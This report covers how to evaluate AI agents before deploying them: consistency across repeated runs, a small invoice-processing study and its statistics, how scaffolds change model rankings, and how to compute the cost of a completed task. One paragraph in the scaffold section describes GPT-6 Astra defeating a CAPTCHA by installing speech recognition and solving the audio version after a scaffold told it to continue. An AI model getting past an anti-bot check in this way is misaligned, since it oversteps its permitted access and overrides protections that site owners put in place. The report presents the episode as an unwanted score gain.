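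The formula applies to a single task, so using it on an average over many tasks can mislead. A model with an average success rate of 90% might succeed nine times in ten on every task, or it might always succeed on 90% of the tasks and never on the others. The chance of eight successes in a row on a randomly chosen task is 43% in the first case and 90% in the second. GPT-4o's results on *τ*-bench, the customer-service benchmark that introduced pass^*k* in 2024, fall between these two patterns. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), it completed 61% of the retail tasks in a single run and 25% in all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%.

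The 20 runs per task by Li and colleagues provide a recent picture.

| Model | Average success in one run | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed in no run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 of 507 (48%) | 106 (21%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 (25%) | 45 (9%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 (16%) | 67 (13%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 (46%) | 147 (29%) |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 (13%) | 31 (6%) |
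| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 (7%) | 54 (11%) |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same average, but Opus 5 passed almost twice as many tasks on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra has a lower average than GPT-5.4 but is far more consistent, as it tends to pass a task always or never. That makes it easier to manage, because the retailer can use tests to find the kinds of request it always fails and send those to a person. Kimi K3, by contrast, passed 94% of the tasks at least once but only 13% on every attempt, so it suits work where a reliable check can pick out a successful attempt.

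Other benchmarks show the same gap. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to pass all three runs of a task rather than at least one. Consistency can also depend on the kind of decision. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) divides analytical tasks by whether the agent should go ahead, change course or stop. GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent when it should go ahead than when it should stop, and the reverse was true of Claude Sonnet 5. On the tasks that called for a change of course, 11 of 13 agents got no task right in all three runs.

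*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) extends the idea beyond success and failure. An agent that reaches the right result can still take different actions each time, which makes it hard to audit, or vary widely in cost from run to run, which makes it hard to budget for. A team can measure both using the logs from a private test.

Repeated runs cannot replace additional cases. With 20 runs of each of the 507 tasks, the standard error of Opus 5's average is 1.9 points. With one run of each, it would have been about 2.1 points, since √(0.665 × 0.335 ÷ 507) ≈ 0.021. The extra runs add little precision because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the set. The purpose of repeated runs is to find cases where the model succeeds only some of the time, and a few runs may not be enough for that. Five runs will show at least one failure on 97% of cases that succeed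 half the time, but on only 41% of those that succeed nine times in ten.

### The invoice study

In *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (World Economic Forum, August 2026), Teo describes a private test in which the most expensive set-up came last. The article draws on a master's project by Teo and a co-author at MIT's Center for Transportation and Logistics. They worked with a company that handles over $75 billion in supplier invoices a year. MIT's student profile *Rui Yang Teo* describes it as a Fortune 100 healthcare company. They built a system of agents that investigates invoice errors, resolves those it can and refers the rest to a person, then ran four configurations of it on the same 44 invoices.

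| Configuration | Resolved without human help | If the figure is a count out of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest reasoning model with a premium document reader | 91% | 40 |
| Budget models | 95% | 42 |
| Mid-tier models | 100% | 44 |
| Strongest reasoning model with a cheaper document reader | not given | – |

All the failures came from one job, spotting duplicate invoices, where the agent had to weigh five competing rules at once. Teo thinks the strongest model deliberated too much. It hedged on borderline matches that a more limited model flagged. In the fourth configuration, the cheaper reader produced messier text, which the premium agent had to clean up first. The agent used about 68% more computation per invoice than it did with the premium reader. Teo also compared a fixed sequence of agents with a design in which a supervisor could send work back. The supervised design was slower and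 used more computation, but resolved exactly the same invoices.

The accuracy result is weaker than it looks. The mid-tier set-up, which was the best, got four more invoices right than the worst. Both handled the same invoices, so the right test uses only those that one got right and the other got wrong. There were four, and all of them favour the mid-tier set-up. If the two were equally good, each of these invoices would be equally likely to favour either one, and all four would favour the same one with probability 2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125. Researchers usually require a probability below 0.05 before they rule out chance. That would take at least six such invoices, all favouring the same set-up, because five would give 0.0625. For the difference between the budget and premium set-ups, the probability is at least 0.5.

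Even 0.125 makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. It was calculated for the largest gap among several configurations, picked after the scores were known, and it treats the four failures as independent although they share a cause. One unclear sentence in the instructions about duplicates could have produced all of them. Teo doesn't name the models or say how many of the 44 invoices were duplicates, and he reports no experiment to test his explanation, such as running the same model with less reasoning.

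The mid-tier system's perfect score also leaves its true failure rate uncertain. If that rate is *q*, the probability of no failures in 44 invoices is (1 − *q*)⁴⁴. This probability stays above 5% until *q* reaches 6.6%, so the results are compatible with a system that fails on about one invoice in fifteen. Dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates this limit, giving 6.8% here.

The nature of the four failures also matters, because Teo counts invoices resolved without human help. If hedging meant that the agent referred a borderline match to a person, the premium set-up caused four extra reviews, which cost much less than paying a supplier twice. He warns that the test invoices contained clearly defined errors, and that the ability to try again might be decisive on ambiguous ones. He also accepts that 44 invoices are too few for a final ranking. The study does not establish that the mid-tier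 system is more accurate, but his advice to test on the actual task and to test components together is sound. The 68% figure supports that advice better than the accuracy scores do.

### How many cases a comparison needs

The number of cases depends on the difference the deployer wants to detect and on how often the two models disagree. Let δ be the difference between their success rates and *d* the share of cases that one model passes and the other fails. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 threshold, the number of cases is approximately

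*n* = (1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − δ²))² ÷ δ².

If the better model fails only on cases that the other also fails, *d* equals δ and the test needs the fewest cases. If their failures are independent, *d* is larger. Real models usually fall between these two extremes, since some cases are hard for all of them.

| Success rates | Cases needed if the better model's failures are all shared | Cases needed if failures are unrelated |
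|---|---|---|
| 70% and 90% | 40 | 65 |
| 80% and 90% | 80 | 200 |
| 90% and 95% | 160 | 440 |
| 98% and 99% | 800 | 2,300 |

This is why the 20 to 50 tasks Anthropic recommends can be enough while a team is still building its agent, when each change tends to have a large effect. But they are too few to choose between two good models. If the true success rates of the premium and mid-tier invoice systems are 91% and 100%, Teo would have needed about 86 invoices for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

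A deployer with a fixed standard needs a different calculation. The company with the document classifier accepts at most 1% wrong labels. Dividing 3 by 300 cases gives 1%, so a model must label 300 randomly chosen documents without an error for the company to be 95% confident that it meets the standard. If the company allows one error, it needs about 475 documents. Someone can label that many in a few days, and the company can run the test again whenever it considers a new model.

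If the team repeats each case, it should average the runs for that case and then compare the models case by case. Treating 44 invoices with five runs each as 220 invoices would greatly overstate the evidence. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends such paired tests because a single pass^*k* figure can hide changes on individual tasks. A new model might become reliable at exchanges and unreliable at refunds with no change in the overall figure.

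### Larger comparisons

Huang and colleagues studied similar work with many more cases, so chance matters much less. Their agents processed 1,980 synthetic invoice cases, using models from 2024 and 2025. Among the open-weight Qwen2.5 models, the success rate rose from 13.9% with 3 billion parameters to 57.3% with 7 billion, 96.6% with 14 billion and 100% with 32 billion. A company that chose the smallest of these would have had an agent that failed on most of its invoices. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 resolved every case, while its smallest version, GPT-4.1 nano, resolved 85.7%.

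The pattern broke at the top of the range. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded on only 95.1% of cases, with 97 failures, while the 32-billion one had none. In all 97, the larger model failed to make a valid call to a database tool. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large on these cases. The gap may still be weak evidence about larger models in general, because synthetic invoices resemble one another and a single recurring error can cause many failures. All the open-weight models also ran in a compressed form, which might have affected some more than others. But the result makes Teo's account more believable, because a larger model did worse than a smaller one on routine invoice work.

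Li and colleagues also found mixed results for smaller models. On their retail tasks, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 20% of the time, against about 80% for the leading models. Fine-tuning it on similar tasks raised its success rate to 42%, which is still far too low for an agent that pays out money. Training raised a 27-billion-parameter model's average across all five businesses from 52% to 61%, about level with GPT-6 Astra, though the training tasks came from the same simulated environment as the test.

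Among the large commercial models, Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Sonnet 4.6, an older model from a cheaper tier, while GPT-6 Astra scored 7 points lower than the older GPT-5.4. Both gaps are more than twice their standard error. The limit on response length may have lowered Astra's score, but a deployer with similar limits would face the same problem.

The evidence supports paying for a stronger model when the cheap candidate is well below the standard the task requires. A small test will show whether it is. When several candidates are close to the standard, a higher-tier model may help, make no difference or do harm, and the deployer needs a larger test to find out which.

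Some differences will be too small to detect at a reasonable cost, so finding no difference doesn't prove that two models are equal. The deployer can still estimate how much worse the cheaper one might be. Suppose the retailer runs Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on 200 random conversations, and each model succeeds on five where the other fails. The estimated difference is zero, with a margin of error of roughly 1.96 × √10 ÷ 200, or 3 percentage points either way. If the retailer can accept a success rate 3 points lower, it can choose between them on cost, resistance to attack and behaviour.

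## How the scaffold and tools change a model's results

A private test measures each model in one scaffold, and the result may not hold in another. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are a recent example. This benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

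### One model in two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% in the organisation's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness. These scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost of the run, Standard | Cost of the run, Provider Adapter |
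|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The harnesses differ in what they carry over from one request to the next. In the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and, like Codex, uses compaction to shorten long histories. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

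OpenAI had already seen the effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and compacted the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its explanation.

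ARC Prize now reports both results. The Standard harness tests all models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter tests each model with the features its provider designed for it. The Provider Adapter result is closer to what a deployer will get, but only if the deployer's scaffold uses those features. A company that connects every model through one generic interface may be discarding Astra's reasoning without knowing it.

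Scores from different harnesses are also easy to mix up. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%.

### Where the differences come from

A model that has learned to work with one scaffold may handle another badly, because scaffolds differ in their tools and the output format they require. PI, a minimal coding scaffold, has four tools: read, write, edit and a command line. DeepSeek's scaffold has 26. Terminus 2, the reference agent for the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, requires the model to write its analysis, plan and commands in JSON, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).

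In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 workflow tasks. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 out of 100 in the OpenCode scaffold and 25.9 in Goose. Goose has no tool for reading text files, because a model can read them through the command line. In 261 runs the researchers inspected, Qwen called non-existent tools 69 times, 68 of them to read a file. Other models used the command line. These calls affected only 33 tasks, so they explain only part of the gap. On some other tasks in Goose, Qwen worked out the main decisions but kept reconsidering the details and never wrote a plan.

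Context trimming can remove evidence before the model sees it. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran in a scaffold called Nanobot, compaction notices replaced new tool results in 38 of 237 inspected runs. In one of those runs, the agent kept rereading small pieces of source code and didn't start writing its repair until the 46th request.

A scaffold's rules for errors and timeouts matter just as much. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a task on which Kimi K3 made the same mistake in two scaffolds, sending the image editor GIMP a command that left it waiting for input. The openJiuwen scaffold stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then found the cause and completed the task. In PI, which sets no default time limit on commands, the run hung until the 40-minute deadline and scored zero. GPT-6 Astra has less trouble in PI because it sets its own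 time limits on more than half of its commands.

OpenHands, another coding scaffold, stops a run after repeated identical failures. It stopped 48 of Kimi's runs because the model kept calling the editing tool without a required argument. A step limit can also stop runs that would have succeeded. In Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol used more than 40 requests on 85 tasks when it ran in Nanobot. A limit of 40 requests would have stopped all 85 runs, including 51 that eventually scored at least 80%.

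Persistence rules can raise a score in ways a deployer would not want. On one task, Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a check meant to keep automated programs out, and asked the user to complete it. Two scaffolds ended the run there, with a score of zero. openJiuwen sent a standard message telling Astra to continue, and Astra then installed speech recognition software, solved the audio version of the CAPTCHA and passed the task.

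The same reasoning effort label can mean different amounts of thinking in different setups. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) accessed models through a software library that translated "high" into 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models. More effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of the 36 combinations they tested.

Instructions can suit one model and hinder another. One benchmark in the same study included an instruction not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld correct answers because it was unsure of its evidence. The scaffold and the benchmark also had conflicting instructions about what to return when an agent found no answer, so some models lost marks for explaining why they had abstained.

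### How often the ranking changes

Researchers have to run the same models in several scaffolds on the same tasks to find out whether the models' ranking changes with the scaffold. Li, Zhou and colleagues did this with five models and four scaffolds on three benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the hardest benchmark, a set of 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
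|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57 | 35 | 30 | 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 52 | 60 | 54 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41 | 43 | 32 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 11 | 17 | 11 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

Opus 5 leads Astra by 8 points in OpenHands but trails it by 30 in PI. Comparing five models in pairs on each of three benchmarks gives 30 comparisons, and in 13 of them the scaffold determines which model scores higher. First place is more stable, with Astra on top in 10 of the 12 combinations of benchmark and scaffold.

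Many of these reversals could be due to chance, since the researchers counted one run per task. Opus 5's lead in OpenHands is five tasks, too few to rule out chance even if Astra solved nothing that Opus 5 missed. Astra's lead in PI is 19 tasks, which is unlikely to be chance. The gap between the two models shifts by 38 points from one scaffold to the other, about three times the shift's standard error. That is the largest of many shifts in the study, but the gap moves in the same direction on the other two benchmarks, by 11 and 8 points. The evidence that the scaffold affects one model more than the other is therefore stronger than the evidence that Opus 5 ever outperforms Astra.

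In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three or four models in four scaffolds, repeating every task four times. The top-scoring model changed with the scaffold on five of the six benchmarks. On the sixth, Terminal-Bench 2, DeepSeek V4 Flash came first in every scaffold. The best scaffold for a model also depended on the task. Kimi K2.7 scored 49% on software repairs in OpenCode and 11% in OpenAI's Codex, but on a test of long-context planning it scored 28% in OpenCode and 54% in Codex.

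In Harness-Bench, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol came first in six of the seven scaffolds. Scores on the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5 to 9.5 points for nine of the ten models, and by 39 points for Qwen. A difference of 5 to 9.5 points may be enough to reverse a 3-point lead between two models, but usually not a 20-point lead.

Some studies find smaller effects. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that the same model's success rate differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was clearly not due to chance. The tokens used per solved task, however, varied up to 40-fold. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long multilingual tasks, GLM-5.1's success rate varied by less than one point across four scaffolds, while other models' rates varied by up to 22.5 points.

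Public leaderboards seldom test every model with every scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard now covers 54 models and 13 scaffolds but lacks results for many of the possible combinations. Kapoor and colleagues had already found that, on web tasks, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with another. A model can therefore rank low because it was tested with a scaffold that doesn't suit it.

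A provider's own scaffold is worth considering, but it may not be the best one for its model. In Li, Zhou and colleagues' study, Claude Code was the best scaffold for Opus 5 on two of three benchmarks, and Codex was never the best for Astra. METR, a research group that tests AI models, found no sign in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) that either product outperformed METR's own scaffolds with Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.

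### Can a better scaffold replace a better model?

Zhang and colleagues report the most hopeful results. As a reference, they ran GPT-5.5 in Codex at its highest effort setting. The Chinese model MiniMax M3, also run in Codex, did worse than GPT-5.5 on five of six benchmarks. The last column shows MiniMax's results in whichever of the four scaffolds suited it best.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 in Codex | MiniMax M3 in Codex | MiniMax M3 in its best scaffold |
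|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-45 (software repairs) | 65.6 | 30.6 | 62.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command line) | 60.4 | 34.6 | 39.6 |
| VitaBench (customer services) | 46.6 | 45.1 | 51.0 |
| LOCA-Bench (long-context planning) | 76.0 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| ClawMark (multi-day office work) | 74.3 | 58.5 | 69.6 |
| AgentSkillOS (choosing and using skills) | 97.6 | 36.4 | 93.5 |

With the right scaffold, MiniMax comes within 5 points of GPT-5.5 or passes it on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench 2, where no scaffold brings it within 20 points. The comparison favours MiniMax because it uses the best of four results for MiniMax but only one result for GPT-5.5, which might also have scored higher in another scaffold.

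Harness-Bench tested its expensive models in every scaffold. At the official prices it used, GLM-5.3-Flash costs $0.15 per million input tokens and GPT-5.6 Sol costs $4. In Codex, Sol met every requirement on 24.8% of tasks and GLM-5.3-Flash on 20.1%. With each model in its best scaffold, GLM-5.3-Flash reached 33.6% and Sol 32.1%, a difference of four tasks out of 274. Sol still had the higher average score (73.1 against 69.9), which gives credit for partly finished work.

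The highest of seven scores is partly due to luck, so Yao and colleagues chose a scaffold for each model on some tasks and measured the result on others. Compared with using one scaffold for all models, this raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 percentage points and left the average score almost unchanged. A deployer can expect to gain a few points from matching the scaffold to the model, which is enough to bring a cheap model up to the standard if it is already close. A larger gain is likely only where the old scaffold was a very bad fit, as Goose was for Qwen.

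Vendors report larger gains. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the company's scaffold, against 30.16% on the official leaderboard. That would put Opus 5 level with Astra's best result, but the claim comes from the scaffold's maker.

### Scaffolding that outlives its model

A team may have built its scaffold around the weaknesses of an older model, with narrow tools and fixed procedures that a newer one does not need. The clearest sign that this can hold a model back comes from CORE-Bench Hard, where agents have to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. The leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists a score of 42.2% for that model with CORE-Agent, a scaffold made for the benchmark. Its page for *Claude Code* lists 77.8% for the same model with that scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus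 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the gap widened after the maintainers corrected some grading errors.

The older Opus 4.1 scored only 42.2% in Claude Code, the same score its successor got in CORE-Agent. The large improvement required both the new model and the new scaffold. Nobody has reported which part of CORE-Agent lowered the newer model's score, so the result doesn't prove that support for weaker models was the cause.

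Stronger models generally seem to depend less on their scaffold. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results on real software repairs, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Opus 4 and 4.5 scored from 73.2% to 77.6%. Harness-Bench found the same tendency across its ten models. The survey also concludes that a scaffold's complexity does not predict how well it works. This fits the invoice study, in which a more elaborate design resolved the same invoices as a simpler one.

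A deployer that buys a stronger model won't necessarily get better results by stripping down the scaffold. Astra had its best Terminal-Bench 4 result in PI, the leanest of the four scaffolds, but Opus 5 had its worst there. Some scaffold features neither help nor hurt. For example, openJiuwen prompts the model to check all requirements again before it finishes. This prompt appeared in 54 of Kimi's 63 Terminal-Bench runs but did not decide the outcome in any of the runs the researchers compared closely. It is safer to remove such features one at a time and repeat the test after each change.

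### A test with two models and two scaffolds

Suppose the company with the coding agent now uses model A in a scaffold it wrote and is considering model B, whose provider also offers a scaffold. The company runs both models in both scaffolds on 200 bugs that its developers have already fixed. These scores are invented.

| | In-house scaffold | B's provider's scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
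| Model A | 82% | 80% | 81% |
| Model B | 76% | 90% | 83% |
| Average | 79% | 85% | 82% |

The best model depends on the scaffold. A wins by 6 points in-house and loses by 10 in the other scaffold. The interaction is the difference between these two gaps:

(82 − 76) − (80 − 90) = 16 points.

If the effects of the model and the scaffold simply added up, the gap between A and B would be the same in both columns and the interaction would be zero. B would then score 83 + 85 − 82 = 86% in its provider's scaffold. It scores 90%, and the extra 4 points come from the pairing. Yao et al. and Zhang et al. use this calculation to find pairings that work unusually well or badly.

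A company that changed one thing at a time would miss the best combination. Replacing A with B in the existing in-house scaffold lowers the score from 82% to 76%, and moving A to the new scaffold lowers it to 80%, but making both changes raises it to 90%. The company might find the cause of B's lower score in its logs. If the in-house scaffold accepts edits only as complete files and B has learned to write short patches, many of B's failures will be rejected edits, and a new editing tool might solve the problem without a new scaffold.

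An interaction is harder to measure than a difference between two models, because it combines the uncertainty of four scores. With 200 cases, its standard error here is about 5.4 points if results on the same case are unrelated, which gives a range of roughly 5 to 27 points. With 50 cases, the range would include zero. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports that, of four models, one complied best with banking rules when a reviewer checked its work and worst when it had to search for the policy. Even with 156 cases for each combination, the evidence for an interaction was only suggestive (*p* = 0.07).

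The company could run the test as follows.

1. Choose two scaffolds it would be willing to deploy, and fix the versions of both scaffolds and both models. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change a model's weights without notice and that resellers may serve compressed versions.
2. Give all four combinations the same cases, permissions and time limits, but let each scaffold manage context in its own way. Check that it keeps the model's reasoning where the provider recommends this, and record how many thinking tokens each effort setting produces.
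3. Run about 20 practice cases in each combination and read the failures. Repair simple faults, such as missing timeouts or error messages that never reach the model, and spend equal effort on both models.
4. Run the 200 test cases in all four combinations, 800 runs in total, in mixed order so that a provider's bad afternoon does not affect only one of them. Record cost as well as success.
5. Compare the best combination with the current one on fresh cases, because the highest of four scores is probably a little too high.

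If 800 runs are too expensive, the company can drop a combination that does very badly in practice, provided it has ruled out a simple fault as the cause. Tests of resistance to attack should use the same combinations, since a scaffold can change those results too.

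## Working out the cost of a completed task

Test runs measure both a model's success rate and its token use, which a deployer needs to compare costs. The comparison should use the cost per completed task, which is total spending on the tasks, including retries, checking and repair, divided by the number done correctly.

### Why the price per token misleads

Suppose the coding agent fixes a bug in 40 steps. The first context is 10,000 tokens long. At each step the model writes 500 tokens, and the scaffold appends them to the context along with 1,500 tokens of tool results, so the context grows by 2,000 tokens a step. If the first context has *a* tokens and each step adds *g*, the number of input tokens sent over *n* steps is

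*na* + *gn*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2.

For this task, the input comes to 400,000 + 1,560,000 = 1.96 million tokens, and the output is 20,000 tokens. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the input costs $7.84 and the output $0.40, for a total of $8.24. Input makes up 95% of the cost even though each output token is five times as expensive.

Suppose another model costs half as much per token but needs 80 steps. It uses 7.12 million input tokens, 3.6 times as many as the more expensive model, because the extra steps come at the end, when the context is longest. The task costs $14.64 ($14.24 for input and $0.40 for output), which is 78% more than with the more expensive model. The half-price model saves money only if it finishes within 58 steps.

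Tool descriptions also add to the input. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the company's standard set of browser tools takes up about 6,600 tokens in each request. Over 40 steps that adds 264,000 tokens, which cost $1.06 at $4 per million. Each web search costs another cent.

The amount of text in a token varies between models. MetaCTO's *Claude API Pricing 2026* estimates that a million tokens hold about 555,000 words in recent Claude models, compared with 750,000 in earlier ones. If so, the same text takes 35% more tokens in the newer models, and costs that much more at the same price per token.

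### What caching saves

Few deployers pay the full input price for every step, because providers charge less for the part of a prompt they have already processed. Storing that part is a cache write, and reusing it is a cache read. In the 40-step task, the first request writes 10,000 tokens to the cache. Each later request writes the 2,000 new tokens and reads the rest. In total, the agent writes 88,000 tokens and reads 1.872 million.

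The table applies Anthropic's list prices of 13 November 2026, in dollars per million tokens, to the same task. The cache lasts five minutes at these prices, so the calculation holds only if the agent never pauses for more than five minutes.

| Model | Input | Output | Cache write | Cache read | 40 steps, no caching | 40 steps, caching | 80 steps, caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $10 | $0.20 | $16.48 | $2.05 | $4.67 |
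| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $5 | $0.20 | $8.24 | $1.21 | $3.03 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $4.12 | $0.61 | $1.52 |
| Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.125 | $0.01 | $0.21 | $0.04 | $0.36 |

Caching cuts the cost with Opus 5.5 from $8.24 to $1.21. It also reduces the extra cost of taking more steps. Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5, but if it needed 80 steps where Opus needed 40, it would cost $1.52 with caching, 25% more than Opus. Without caching, it would cost 78% more.

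Fable 5.2 costs twice as much as Opus 5.5 for input and output but the same for cache reads, so it costs 1.7 times as much over 40 steps and 1.5 times as much over 80. For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic charges five times as much for the whole request, including the cached part, once the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. The agent passes that limit at step 47, so doubling the steps from 40 to 80 makes the task nine times as expensive.

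These savings depend on how long the agent pauses between steps. If the coding agent waits six minutes for a test suite before its last step, the cache expires and the agent has to write all 88,000 tokens again, which adds $0.41 with Opus 5.5. Anthropic also sells a cache that lasts an hour, at $8 per million tokens written. Using it throughout would add $0.26 to the 40-step task, so it is the cheaper choice if one long pause near the end is likely.

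They also depend on the scaffold not changing the beginning of the context, because the provider must then reprocess everything after the change. *Think or Remember* (2026) tested this by continuing partly completed agent runs in two ways, with the model's earlier reasoning kept or removed. Removing it shortened the context. Across 103 such pairs, removal was cheaper when the researchers priced the runs without caching, but more expensive when the cache covered the model's own output.

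In a simulated science environment, three of four Qwen3 models cost 1.7 to 1.9 times as much to run when the reasoning was removed, with no clear difference in success. On questions that require combining several documents, removing it may have saved a little money, but the share of fully correct answers fell by 9 to 23 percentage points across all four models. A deployer that trims context to save tokens should therefore check both the cost and the success rate.

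Anthropic takes 50% off the price of input and output tokens for batches of requests that don't need an immediate answer. This would suit an overnight document classifier whose owner allows hosted models, but not an agent that is talking to a customer.

### Token use in real coding tasks

Real runs vary much more than the 40-step example. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 16,000 runs, all in the OpenHands scaffold. On average, these tasks used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a coding question answered in one go.

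Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The models ranked in much the same order by token use on the 230 tasks that all eight solved, so harder tasks don't explain the difference. The models that used the most tokens opened and edited more files, and around half of these actions repeated an earlier action on the same file. All eight models date from 2025, so their ranking is out of date, but the results show how much token use can differ between good models.

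The same model also used very different numbers of tokens on the same task. On average, the most expensive of its four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. A few very long runs can make up most of the total cost, so a deployer should budget using the mean cost of a run rather than the median.

Using more tokens did not reliably bring more success. Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a task by cost. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Models that used more tokens were generally more accurate than other models, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 did well at low cost, and Kimi K2 had the highest cost and the lowest accuracy.

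This doesn't prove that the extra tokens were useless. An agent that makes a mistake early may need many more steps to recover, so high token use can result from problems as well as cause them. A strict spending limit would stop some runs that would have failed, but also some that were about to succeed.

Agents usually used more tokens on the 100 tasks that no model solved than on the tasks that every model solved. The increase was under 0.5 million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and about 2 million for Kimi K2. The average cost of a run must therefore include failed runs, or a model that uses many tokens before failing will look cheaper than it is.

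Neither people nor models could predict the cost of a task well. Of the tasks that experts expected to take less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour. The models' predictions of their token use had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and every model tended to guess too low. A pilot on the deployer's own tasks is a better basis for a budget.

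Cached input was the largest expense for Sonnet 4.5 in every phase of the work. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a different split at Kimi K3's list prices. At low reasoning effort, cached input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost, while output made up 4% of the tokens but 54% of the cost. The split depends on prices as well as behaviour. In the 40-step example, cache writes, cache reads and output each account for about a third of Opus 5.5's $1.21. If cache reads cost a tenth of the input price, as they do on most of Anthropic's older models, they would be the largest expense.

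The dollar figures for GPT-5 in Bai and colleagues' study may be too high. The formula in their appendix charges cached input at a fifth of the ordinary price, but the list price they quote is a tenth. If they used that formula, GPT-5 cost less than they report, though the token counts are unaffected.

A clearer description of the task may raise success more cheaply than extra reasoning does. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, an agent given only the original report of one bug fixed it 47% of the time at low effort and 99% of the time at high and maximum effort. With ten more-structured descriptions of the same bug, it succeeded in 99.6% of runs overall. Most of the other tasks in the study were so easy that the description made little difference.

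### Adding the cost of repair

When a run fails, the deployer has paid for the tokens and somebody still has to do the task. Let *c* be the average cost of a run, *p* the success rate and *r* the average cost of repairing a failure. The expected cost is

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *r*.

If people notice and repair every failure, all the tasks end up correct, so this is also the cost per completed task.

In this invented example, one model costs $0.60 a run and succeeds 92% of the time, while another costs $0.10 and succeeds 80% of the time.

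| Cost of repairing a failure | Model at $0.60 and 92% | Model at $0.10 and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.68 | $0.30 |
| $4.17 | $0.93 | $0.93 |
| $20 | $2.20 | $4.10 |

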